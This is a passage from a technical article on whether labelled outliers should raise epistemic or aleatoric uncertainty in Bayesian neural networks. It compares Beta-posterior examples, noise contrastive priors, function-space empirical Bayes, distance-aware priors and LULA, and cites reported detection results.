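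| Next label | Probability | Posterior | Variance of $q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | Beta(9, 1) | 0.0082 |
| Cat | 90% | Beta(10, 1) | 0.0069 |
| Dog | 10% | Beta(9, 2) | 0.0124 |
| Average over both | | | 0.0074 |

The surprising dog label raises the variance by half, but the average variance over the possible labels still falls. Cook (2026), in *Posterior variance*, contrasts this model with the Gaussian one, where every observation lowers the variance. In the Beta model, every observation raises the precision, $a + b$.

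The average in the table weights the two labels by the model's own probabilities. If people labelled radios by tossing a coin, half the labels would be "dog" and the average variance after one label would be 0.0096, higher than at the start. This kind of increase is temporary. If every label is "dog", the variance peaks at 0.0153 after four labels and drops below its starting value after seventeen.

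Variance can rise without a rise in epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information. The dog label in the table lowers the mutual information slightly, from 0.061 to 0.060 bits. A large rise in mutual information requires a small group of networks that differ sharply from the rest. Jonathan Rougier describes a similar case in a comment on *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026). In a mixture of a probable narrow distribution and an improbable wide one, a surprising value shifts belief to the wide one.

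For the radio, suppose that 99% of the posterior is on networks that give "cat" a probability of 0.99, and that the other 1% is spread evenly over all values of $q$. One "dog" label raises the second group's share to 34%, and epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.025 to 0.48 bits. So conditioning on an outlier can make the networks disagree much more. But after ten "cat" and ten "dog" labels, epistemic uncertainty falls to 0.032 bits, and after fourteen of each it is lower than before the first label.

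A model can also become less certain when it relearns its hyperparameters, the settings that stay constant in a fixed kernel. A comment under *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) gives the example of an election forecast. One more poll usually makes the forecast more certain, but a poll that reveals volatile opinion can make it less certain, because opinion could move further before election day.

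Shah and colleagues work this out for a Gaussian process whose overall scale is unknown, which turns it into a Student-t process. After $n$ observations, the usual posterior variance gets multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + \beta - 2}{\nu + n - 2}$$

where $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are and $\beta$ measures how large the observed values are relative to the prior, with an average of $n$. Take $\nu = 5$ and the earlier variances of 1 and 0.25. A single observed value of 3 gives a factor of 2.55. The variance at that input is then 0.51 instead of 0.2, and far away it is 2.55 instead of 1.

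This would not help detect outliers, because the factor is the same everywhere and leaves the ranking of inputs by variance unchanged. Relearning the length scale of an RBF kernel can change the ranking. With one training point and a noise variance of 0.02, halving the length scale from 1 to 0.5 raises the variance at a distance of 1 from 0.64 to 0.98.

The remaining exception is a misspecified model, one that contains no correct description of the data. Suppose the model contains only the two networks from the earlier table, one giving cat 99% and dog 1% and the other the reverse, and that radios are labelled cat or dog at random. When the two labels are equally common, the evidence cancels and epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.92 bits. Two extra cat labels make the odds 9,801 to 1 in favour of the first network, and epistemic uncertainty falls below 0.001 bits. Two more dog labels then restore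 it to 0.92 bits. After twenty random labels, there is an 18% chance of an exact tie; otherwise, the model is almost certain of one animal. It can never settle on 50/50 because neither network predicts it.

### From ignorance to known randomness

Most neural networks can represent 50/50. To follow what random labels do in that case, start from Beta(1, 1), which spreads the networks evenly over all values of $q$, and observe $n$ labels of each class for the same kind of outlier. The posterior is Beta$(n+1, n+1)$. Its mean is always one half, so total uncertainty is always 1 bit. The aleatoric part, in bits, is

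$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{k=n+2}^{2n+2} \frac{1}{k}$$

| Labels observed | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 1 cat, 1 dog | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| 10 cat, 10 dog | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 100 cat, 100 dog | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 20 cat | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.028 |

The averaged prediction is the same in the first four rows, but the reason for it changes. At first the networks' predictions about radios cover the full range of probabilities. After ten random labels of each class, nearly all the networks predict close to 50/50, so the uncertainty now comes mostly from randomness in the labels rather than ignorance about radios.

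The last row has as many labels as the third, and epistemic uncertainty falls by about the same amount. Total uncertainty differs greatly between the two rows because it depends on which labels arrive. Under Beta(1, 1), all 21 splits of twenty labels are equally probable, and the average aleatoric uncertainty across them stays at 0.721. Aleatoric uncertainty rises in the third row only because the labels are balanced.

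We can therefore keep total uncertainty on outliers high by giving them random labels, but we cannot expect those labels to produce lasting disagreement. Disagreement has to come from the prior, and labelled outliers tend to reduce it.

### Would more knowledge give the radio a label?

Wang and Aitchison's radio argument implies that this loss of disagreement is correct. Even if we knew everything about how people sort pictures into cats and dogs, we could not work out which label a radio should have. On this view, when networks give radios confident but conflicting labels, every one of those networks is wrong.

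They contrast the radio with cases in classification with rejection, where a system refers difficult inputs to a human expert. A doctor may be able to diagnose a scan that the system could not, because the scan has a right answer and the doctor has more information, but no expert could give a right answer for the radio.

The argument depends on the network already having a basis for treating radios as unlabelable, and training only on cats and dogs provides none. Nothing in that data distinguishes a radio from an unfamiliar breed of dog, and it would be odd for all the plausible networks to predict exactly 50/50 for a radio. They should all predict 50/50 only after learning about radios.

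### The case for disagreement

People who want epistemic uncertainty to rise on outliers mostly have that starting point in mind. Hofman and colleagues reason that a model has not seen the outliers' domain in training and so "should register *higher* epistemic uncertainty" there. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) proposes a prior for this purpose. Its motivating cases include patients with rare or new conditions, for whom an overconfident prediction could be dangerous.

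Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. The forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate 20% but be very unsure of that estimate for lack of data. A single probability can't show how sure the forecaster is of it. A model whose networks all answer 50/50 about a new kind of patient would be certain of that probability, like the forecaster in the first case, when it ought to be unsure of it.

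The difference matters in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. The earlier pair of networks, which predict 99/1 and 1/99, together give a 50% chance of error on a new example, but one label for an example of the same kind would cut that to about 2%. If both networks predict 50/50, the chance of error is also 50%, and a label would not change it.

Hafner and colleagues accordingly look for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty but little noise. In their regression experiments, the probability of choosing an input is proportional to

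$$\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)^2$$

An input with an epistemic variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 is a hundred times as likely to be chosen for labeling as one with these values reversed. A method that forced agreement on every outlier would remove the reason to label the unfamiliar inputs the model could learn most from.

The type of disagreement between networks also matters. Hofman and colleagues tested active learning on handwritten digits and medical images. The model needed the fewest labels when it chose inputs on which the networks disagreed about the most probable class. Mutual information, their best measure for detecting outliers, needed more labels because it also responds to differences in confidence between networks that predict the same class.

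If a model's epistemic uncertainty about radios stays high, an active learner will keep requesting labels for them, and people can only label them at random. In the Beta example, twenty random labels reduce this uncertainty from 0.279 to 0.032 bits. Telling the model in advance that radios have no label would make those twenty labels unnecessary. So even for active learning, epistemic uncertainty should be low on outliers known to have no label and high on outliers the model has no evidence about.

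### Unknown, ambiguous and undefined labels

The two sides also have different kinds of outliers in mind. A patient with a rare condition has a correct diagnosis that the model has not yet learned. Wang and Aitchison acknowledge that an image can be unlike the training digits and still show a clear digit, but they use the term OOD only for inputs with no well-defined label.

Li and colleagues use standard names for the two cases. A covariate shift changes the input but preserves the label, as when handwritten digits become typed ones. A semantic shift introduces a class for which the model has no label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) also distinguishes inputs with no true label from truly ambiguous ones, which lie where two classes overlap. A photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog is ambiguous in this sense, but it need not be an outlier.

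| Input | Correct label | Networks with no evidence about such inputs | Networks after many labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crayon cat | Cat, but unknown to the model | Should disagree | Agree on cat |
| Blurred pet | Cat or dog, but the image does not settle which | Should disagree | Agree on the proportion of cats |
| Radio | None | Should disagree | Agree on 50/50 if people choose at random |

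The three inputs call for the same response at first and different responses later, which limits what we can learn about an unfamiliar input from the aleatoric and epistemic parts of its uncertainty. In the Beta(1, 1) example, the crayon cat and the radio both start with 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Enough labels would remove the full bit of total uncertainty for the crayon cat and none of it for the radio, so the initial epistemic figure doesn't correctly predict the reduction for either input.

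This agrees with *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, in which Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information only estimates how far total uncertainty will eventually fall, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate with little data. They found large errors even in simple models with exact inference, where infinite data was certain to reveal the true process, and the model's forecasts of its own future data were poor. They also note that uncertainty can rise after a particular set of observations, and that the true expected change depends on how people collect the data.

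Once the networks have learned to agree on 50/50 for radios, as they do for blurred pets, neither part of the uncertainty can separate the two, although only the radios are outliers. Li and colleagues measured a related problem in networks trained on ImageNet without outlier exposure. The networks were unsure how to label some ordinary ImageNet images that show objects from several classes. Using the uncertainty of the prediction to tell these images from real outliers gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Making predictions on outliers less certain would help to separate them from clear images, but would help much less with ambiguous ones.

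### Is the split the right way to ask?

Both sides of the dispute assume that the two parts of the formula correspond to randomness and ignorance. Young gives a reason to doubt this that applies directly to a network that predicts 50/50. In a version of the hidden-coin example where each label in the second region matches the coin 90% of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty in that region is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and their measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits during training.

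When the coin is unknown, the best single prediction is 50/50, so every network learned to predict that, and the formula counted the uncertainty about the coin as aleatoric. Agreement on 50/50 can therefore mean either that a label is random or that every network has averaged over the same missing information. The exposure loss creates the same ambiguity because it trains each network separately towards a uniform prediction.

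Other critics object to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. Kirchhof and colleagues argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) that popular definitions of the two directly contradict each other. *Position* (2025) collects this and other criticisms of the distinction.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and its possible losses instead. They then define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which a given way of collecting data would lower that loss. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds on this work with a formula that includes a term for the gap between the model's beliefs and an external reference.

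We can settle part of the argument about radios by looking at the decision the system has to make. Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and passing the image to a person incurs a loss of 0.3. If the averaged prediction is 50/50, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should pass the image on whether or not its networks agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* likewise observes that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide now. A detector that uses total uncertainty can therefore work with either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, but the source matters when deciding which data to collect.

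It is also hard to tell from experiments which kind of uncertainty a method has produced. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used ImageNet to train twelve kinds of model that give a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles and Laplace approximations. They used the standard formula to split each model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, then compared how the two parts ranked the test images. The rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

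Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have less experience of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated, using a different decomposition, that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also tested detection of images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, whose labels were still correct. Disagreement ought to be most informative on these outliers, yet measures of disagreement were often not the best scores for detecting them.

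The uncertainty of an ordinary network was nearly unrelated (rank correlation 0.15) to the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about an image, and it detected the corrupted images best. However, it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became stronger.

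## Can high uncertainty on outliers be written into the prior?

Labels tend to make networks agree, so a modeller who wants disagreement about radios could put it into the prior instead. Before any data arrive, the plausible networks would give widely different answers for radios. The labelled photographs would then make the networks agree about cats, dogs and similar images but still disagree about other images, so uncertainty on outliers would only need to stay at its initial level rather than rise.

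A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel already has a prior that gives high uncertainty on outliers, because its variance starts at 1 everywhere and falls only near the training inputs. It is hard to give a neural network such a prior.

### Weights have no location

Most Bayesian networks start from an independent, zero-mean Gaussian prior on each weight, but weights are not tied to particular regions of the input space. For example, in the model $f(x) = wx$ with a standard normal prior on $w$, the prior variance of $f(x)$ is $x^2$, which is 0.01 at $x = 0.1$ and 100 at $x = 10$. If the training data lie around $x = 10$, prior uncertainty is low near zero, where there are no data, and high near the data. Changing the variance of $w$ multiplies the prior variance of $f(x)$ by the same factor at every $x$, so it cannot make the prior uncertainty higher near zero than near the data.

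Larger networks are more flexible, but their weights are just as hard to connect to particular inputs. Hafner and colleagues add that many settings of the weights produce the same function, and that the meaning of a weight prior depends on how the network is parameterised. They therefore stated their prior in terms of inputs and outputs.

### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner and colleagues make stand-ins for outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs, $\tilde x = x + \epsilon$. Nobody can sample every possible outlier, so they hypothesize that uncertainty imposed just outside the training data will spread to the rest of the input space. As the target for the output at $\tilde x$, they choose a wide normal distribution centred on $y$, the label of the original example, so the network should still predict similar labels for nearby inputs, but with low confidence.

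The main version is for regression. The network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance, and only the last-layer weights that produce the mean have a distribution, $q(\theta)$. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,\mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_\mu^2)\,\big\Vert\, q(\mu(\tilde x))\,\big]$$

The left-hand term rewards a good fit to the data. The KL term compares the wide target with the distribution of predicted means across networks and does not depend on the noise variance. If all the networks predict the same mean, the KL term stays high even when they predict a large noise variance. It falls only when their means differ, so this prior raises epistemic uncertainty, whereas the exposure loss discourages disagreement among the networks.

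Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the networks' means are centred correctly. The penalty is 47.2 nats if the means have a standard deviation of 0.1, but 1.8 nats if it is 10, so the KL term penalizes too little disagreement far more than too much. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term would swap these values. Hafner and colleagues' derivation leads to the swapped version, although they saw no significant difference between the two in preliminary experiments.

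The derivation has another gap. It replaces the KL divergence between distributions over weights in the usual variational objective with one between distributions over outputs. The two are equal only if different weights always give different functions, but in neural networks different weights can give the same function. Hafner and colleagues therefore call the result an approximation.

They also describe the prior as pseudo-data. In this description, we draw an imagined label for $\tilde x$ from the wide distribution, fit networks to it, and repeat this with new draws. Fitting any one draw would make the networks agree, as the previous section showed, but the labels change between draws, so networks fitted to different draws would disagree.

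The 2018 experiments mostly tested active learning. In the one-dimensional task, labels were available only in two bands of a noisy sine curve, but the test points also covered the regions outside them. Each model started with 10 labels and chose one more every 1,000 epochs. The final root mean squared error averaged 1.46 for the ordinary network and 0.75 for the Bayesian network with a standard weight prior, with large spreads around both averages. The models with the noise contrastive prior did better than either. The differences were larger in negative log predictive density (lower is better), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Bayesian network scored 10.3 and the ordinary network about 130 million.

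The second task was to predict flight delays from eight variables, with 700,000 flights available for labelling and 100,000 later flights as the test set. Models began with 10 labels and added 10 at a time. With the noise contrastive prior, the Bayesian network had the lowest test error, while the test density of the models without the prior kept getting worse as they overfitted the few labels. The advantage disappeared when the models trained on all 700,000 flights. The negative log predictive density was 4.38 with or without the prior, and the error was 24.71 minutes with it and 24.59 without. A prior should have little effect when data are abundant and the test flights resemble the training flights. The evidence for this method therefore comes from regression with small training sets, not from images of unfamiliar objects.

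### Pretend labels for the logits

Classifiers need a different target, because a class has no mean to spread out. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, use the fact that equal logits give equal probabilities. They pick a set of inputs called context points, $\hat x$, and attach a pretend observation to each: every logit is zero, give or take some noise. Bayes' rule turns these observations and an ordinary weight prior into a posterior, which then serves as the prior for the labelled data. They call the method function-space empirical Bayes. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the new prior is

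$$-\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\hat x)^\top\, C^{-1} f_k(\hat x) \;-\; \frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad C = h(\hat x)\,h(\hat x)^\top + I$$

Here $f_k(\hat x)$ lists the logits of class $k$ at the context points, and $h(\hat x)$ contains the features that a fixed network, either pretrained or random, computes for those points. The constants $\tau_f$ and $\tau_\theta$ set the strength of the two penalties.

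The matrix $C$ makes the prior favour smooth functions. If two context points have identical features of length 1, giving them logits of 1 and −1 incurs three times the penalty of giving both a logit of 1. The penalty depends on the size of the logits rather than on confidence. With one such point and $\tau_f = 1$, logits of 3 and 1 for the two classes have a penalty of 2.5, while logits of 5 and 5 have a penalty of 12.5, even though they give a 50/50 prediction.

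A ResNet-18 trained on FashionMNIST, with handwritten Japanese characters (the KMNIST dataset) as context points, detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.999, against 0.949 for ordinary training. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as context, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.930 to 0.994. When the network started from ImageNet weights, the AUROC rose from 0.963 to 0.989 and accuracy stayed at 96.2%.

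Yet the method does not produce disagreement between networks, because Rudner and colleagues fix the variance of the weights at a value so small, for example $10^{-20}$, that all networks drawn from the distribution are practically identical. They describe the models they tested as deterministic. The entropy that detects the outliers is therefore aleatoric, and the method works much like outlier exposure with a squared penalty on logits.

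### Observing that a network has the right property

An outlier exposure loss could not go into Bayes' rule as it stood, because a factor there has to be the probability of some observation. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, describe a general way to supply one. They introduce a binary variable $Z$, where $Z = 1$ means that the network has some desired property, and define

$$P(Z = 1 \mid \theta) = \exp\big(-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[c(\hat x, \hat y, \theta)]\big)$$

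The cost $c$ is never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Conditioning on $Z = 1$ gives a prior that favours networks with a low average cost on the context data.

They wanted classifiers to be accurate on rare groups, such as land birds photographed over water, rather than to detect outliers. Their cost function is a classification loss on data in which those groups have extra weight. The worst group's accuracy on a bird dataset rose from 74.9% to 93.8%. But they list high uncertainty on chosen inputs as another property that $Z$ could stand for.

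To illustrate that case, let $c$ be the exposure loss minus its smallest possible value. Then $\log P(Z = 1 \mid \theta)$ is the outlier term of the 2018 exposure objective, up to a constant. For the radio and $\lambda = 1$, $P(Z = 1 \mid \theta)$ is 1 for a network that predicts 50/50 and 0.20 for one that predicts 99/1 or 1/99. Suppose the prior puts half its mass on the first network and a quarter on each of the other two. Conditioning on $Z = 1$ raises the share of the 50/50 network to 83%. Total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, but the epistemic part drops from 0.46 to 0.15 bits. So the construction makes outlier exposure formally Bayesian, and it raises aleatoric uncertainty.

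This result is hard to avoid with any penalty on confidence, because $c$ is a function of a single network's weights and so cannot measure disagreement between networks.

The construction also doesn't explain why anyone should accept the penalty. Any non-negative loss can be turned into a probability this way, and the modeler sets $Z = 1$ rather than observing it. The choice of $\lambda$ is still arbitrary. Raising it to 10 lowers the probability for the 99/1 network from 0.20 to about one in ten million. Because the formula averages the penalty over the context data, a million radios count no more than ten. *Mind the GAP* concedes that a poor choice of observation model leads to a poor posterior.

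Later work has put uncertainty itself into $Z$. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed a fine-tuning prior that favours weights with high predictive uncertainty on inputs unlike the data. They report better calibration and better detection of new classes for images and text.

Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, apply the same derivation to predicting deaths in hospital from chest X-rays and patient records. Their cost is again a squared distance of the logits from zero, and training averages it over networks drawn from the approximate posterior. The average square of a logit equals the square of its mean plus its variance:

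$$\mathbb{E}_q[f^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_q(f)$$

Two networks with logits of 3 and −3 therefore receive the same penalty as two networks that both give logits of 3. The penalty reduces both confidence and disagreement between networks at the context points, so the uncertainty it adds there is again aleatoric, even though this model keeps a real distribution over weights.

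Lechuga López and colleagues used corrupted versions of training cases as context points, plus cases whose X-ray and record did not seem to match. They measured how well the model predicts deaths when it passes its most uncertain cases to a person, averaging the AUROC over different shares of cases passed on. For deaths within three months, this average was 0.683 with the new prior, 0.581 for a Bayesian network with a standard prior and 0.582 for an ordinary network. The new prior improved the ranking of patients by uncertainty, but the error in its stated probabilities was larger than the ordinary network's at all four time horizons. Since many of the context points were real patients with known outcomes, we can learn little from these results about inputs that have no label.

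### Priors that set the spread

Suppose the logit for a radio has a prior variance of 9. A pretend observation that the logit equals zero, with a noise variance of 2, reduces the variance to 1.6. If we instead use a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 9 as the prior and leave out the pretend observation, the variance stays at 9 until real data reduce it. Both approaches discourage large logits during training, and their penalties can look almost identical in code.

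Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *FSP-LAPLACE*. They choose a Gaussian process prior that describes plausible functions, including how much they should vary at each input. They first train one network with a penalty for departing from this prior at a random batch of context points. They then apply a Laplace approximation whose spread comes from the Gaussian process at a larger set of context points. Numerical errors could make this spread too large, so they remove directions from the approximation until the variance at every context point is no higher than the prior variance. This limit is justified because data never raise the variance in a Gaussian model.

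The variance rises towards its prior value away from the data, so the method raises epistemic uncertainty. The training penalty also pulls the central network's logits towards zero at the context points, which adds some aleatoric uncertainty. The published image results do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, instead let the spread of the weights depend on the input in question:

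$$p(\theta \mid x_*) = \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; (\sigma_0 + e^{\phi} d(x_*))^2 I\big)$$

The distance $d(x_*)$ is measured between the features of $x_*$ and those of the nearest training example. It is zero on the training set, so training is unchanged. At prediction time, the method reweights networks from the ordinary posterior to reflect the wider prior at $x_*$. A single number, $\phi$, controls how fast the prior widens. Detommaso and colleagues choose it so that average predictions are close to uniform on outliers or, for images, on validation examples that the network got wrong. Changing $\phi$ alters only the spread of the weights, so the extra uncertainty is mainly epistemic. In their small examples, the epistemic variance grows away from the data.

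Their image tests use the confidence of the averaged prediction to detect outliers. For a network trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.703 to 0.997. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.967 to 0.952 on house numbers and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. The benefit was largest where the original posterior was most overconfident. Reweighting also cannot add networks that the original posterior did not supply.

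### Someone has to choose the region

Every method that relies on context points needs a person or a program to pick them, which is the reason D'Angelo and Henning compared such priors to training on outliers. Cinquin and colleagues' results show how much depends on the choice. They measured how accurately a single threshold on uncertainty separates ordinary images from outliers:

| Training set | Laplace, standard weight prior | Function prior, random context points | Function prior, KMNIST context points |
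| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.977 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.801 | 0.797 | 0.994 |

With random context points, the elaborate prior was no better than the standard one. It did better only when the context points were Japanese characters, which resemble the images commonly used as test outliers for these datasets. Cinquin and colleagues do not label the context points as outliers, and the Gaussian process prior is meant to hold at every input, but the network matches it only near the inputs where training enforces it.

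Hafner and colleagues perturb training inputs instead of collecting outliers, and their flight-delay results hardly depended on how much noise they added. But the flight data has only eight input variables, so the noise has far fewer directions to cover than it would in a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that training an image classifier on noisy stand-ins for outliers does not prepare it for other outliers.

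In *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors*, Hao, Tang and colleagues (2026) show a vision–language model a few training images, have it write prompts for similar images, and use the pictures generated from those prompts as context points. The rest follows the 2023 method with zero logits, except that dropout supplies the distribution over networks. The penalty therefore still works mainly through aleatoric uncertainty. Hao and colleagues report better outlier detection than several other methods on four image datasets, including with very little training data.

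They also say that nobody needs to inspect or filter the generated images. This seems optimistic, because their example varies the digit and the stroke style, so many of the images would be valid digits with a correct label. For those images, the prior favors a 10% probability on each digit, while the training data support a confident prediction.

### May a prior depend on the data?

A prior should come before the data, yet most of these priors use the training inputs. For a classifier this is less of a problem than it sounds. Its likelihood describes labels given inputs, so Bayes' rule can condition on the inputs throughout:

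$$p(\theta \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x)$$

Choosing context points by looking only at images is legitimate. The inputs alone do not favour one network over another in the likelihood, as in the unlabelled radio example, so using them to set the prior does not count any evidence twice.

Using a label in both the prior and the likelihood, however, counts it twice. If one cat label is used this way, a Beta(1, 1) distribution turns into Beta(3, 1) instead of Beta(2, 1), and the predicted probability of "cat" is 75% instead of 67%. The noise contrastive prior has a mild form of this flaw, because it centres its target on the training label. Hafner and colleagues mention a fixed centre, such as zero, as an alternative, which would remove the flaw. One variant that Lechuga López and colleagues tested also has the flaw, because its context points are the training examples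 with the highest loss, which depends on their labels. Choosing $\phi$ in distance-aware priors also uses labels, but they come from held-out examples, as in most machine learning tuning.

Distance-aware priors are a harder case because they also depend on the test input. Suppose we ask for a joint prediction on two photographs, one of a cat and one of a radio. The pair's distance from the training data is that of its more distant member, the radio, so the prior widens for the cat too, and the prediction for the cat changes although we have learned nothing new about cats. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that joint and separate predictions differ, and they use separate ones. They defend this dependence on the input by arguing that the weights of a deep network have no clear meaning, so nothing justifies assuming that they are independent of the inputs. That is a fair criticism of the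 standard prior, but their approach gives a different distribution over the same weights for each set of test inputs, which is closer to a rule for inflating uncertainty than to a prior in the usual sense.

### Different priors for radios and drawings

Using imagined observations is ordinary Bayesian practice. Hafner and colleagues point out that the parameters of a Beta prior act like counts of imagined successes and failures. The effect on outliers depends on which prior the imagined observations produce. The table compares three priors for the probability of "cat", all of which predict 50/50 at first.

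| Prior | Epistemic uncertainty | Predicted probability of "cat" after one cat label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.279 bits | 67% |
| Beta(11, 11) | 0.032 bits | 52% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.806 bits | 92% |

Beta(11, 11) is Beta(1, 1) plus ten imagined labels of each class. Imagined labels can only raise the parameters, so no number of them can turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(0.1, 0.1), under which most networks are nearly certain of one animal or the other. Zero-logit observations and penalties on confidence can't do this either, because they move a prior towards agreement on 50/50. To get strong disagreement, one has to specify it directly, as noise contrastive priors and the Gaussian process prior do.

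For radios, agreement on 50/50 is the better prior if one already knows that they have no label. For the crayon cat it would be a serious mistake, because the model would learn the label much more slowly. With a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, one labelled drawing makes the model 92% sure that such drawings show cats, whereas with Beta(11, 11) it takes 88 labelled drawings to reach 90%.

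## What happens when a network is trained directly to report epistemic uncertainty on outliers?

A modeller can train a network to output epistemic uncertainty directly instead of relying on a prior to produce disagreement. The loss is lower when the network reports high uncertainty on proxy outliers and low uncertainty on ordinary inputs. This method doesn't need a likelihood for outliers, but the reported uncertainty may no longer measure what the model has yet to learn.

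### Hidden units that only add variance

A Laplace approximation estimates the spread of the weights from the curvature of the loss around the trained network. In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) found a way to change this spread without changing the central prediction. Their method, LULA, adds hidden units to a trained network and sets to zero every weight from a new unit to an original unit or an output, so the new units respond to inputs without affecting the output.

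The zero weights still have a variance in the approximate posterior, so networks drawn from it give them small non-zero values. This makes the outputs differ. For a network with one output and a separate variance for each weight, a linear approximation gives the new output variance as

$$\tilde v(x) = v(x) + \sum_j \hat\sigma_j^2\, \hat g_j(x)^2 \;\ge\; v(x)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the original variance, $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the $j$-th added weight, and $\hat g_j(x)$ is the output's sensitivity to that weight. For a zero weight in the last layer, the sensitivity is the activation of the new unit. The added terms are squares, so the variance cannot fall.

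Suppose a new unit has an activation of 4 for a radio and 0 for every training photograph. The training data then contain no information about its outgoing weight, so the weight's variance stays at its prior value, say 1. The unit adds 4² × 1 = 16 to the variance of the radio's logit. If the mean logit is 3 and the networks otherwise agree, confidence drops from 95% to 75%, and about nine tenths of the added uncertainty is epistemic. If the unit also had an activation of 4 on 100 training photographs that the network labels with 95% confidence, it would add only 0.2 to the variance. Useful units are therefore active on outliers and inactive on ordinary images.

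To find such units, Kristiadi and colleagues train the weights leading into them to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D_{\text{in}}} H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal D)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal D_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal D_{\text{out}}} H\big[p(y \mid x', \mathcal D)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. They used 2,000 held-out images as ordinary inputs and shrunken ImageNet photographs as proxy outliers. Training took about 20 seconds, after which they computed a new Laplace approximation.

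The exact posterior of the enlarged network depends only on its prior and the labelled images, so it would be the same for any choice of outliers. LULA uses the outliers to choose the point around which to approximate that posterior. A Laplace approximation assumes that this point is a local maximum of the posterior, but with the usual Gaussian prior it may not be, because the prior density also peaks at zero for the added units' incoming weights.

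The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six outlier datasets. The detection score is the highest class probability, so it reflects total uncertainty. The last column gives results for a network that was trained with outlier exposure on the same ImageNet images and then given a Laplace approximation.

| Training set | Laplace | Laplace with LULA | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
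| MNIST | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| SVHN | 25.5 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

LULA improved the Laplace approximation on three of the four training sets and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, most of the nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from one outlier dataset, uniform random noise, where FPR95 fell from 73.9% to 31.3%. The gain averaged 2.3 points on the other five datasets and was only one point on CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier exposure did better than LULA on every training set, and adding LULA to it lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 only from 27.4% to 26.7%.

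A regression experiment on a housing dataset measured the spread across networks directly. LULA raised the average standard deviation from 1.26 to 1.37 on test data and from 223 to 378 on random inputs far outside the data. But the training and test outliers came from the same uniform distribution, so this does not show that the effect carries over to new kinds of outlier.

### A network that outputs a distribution

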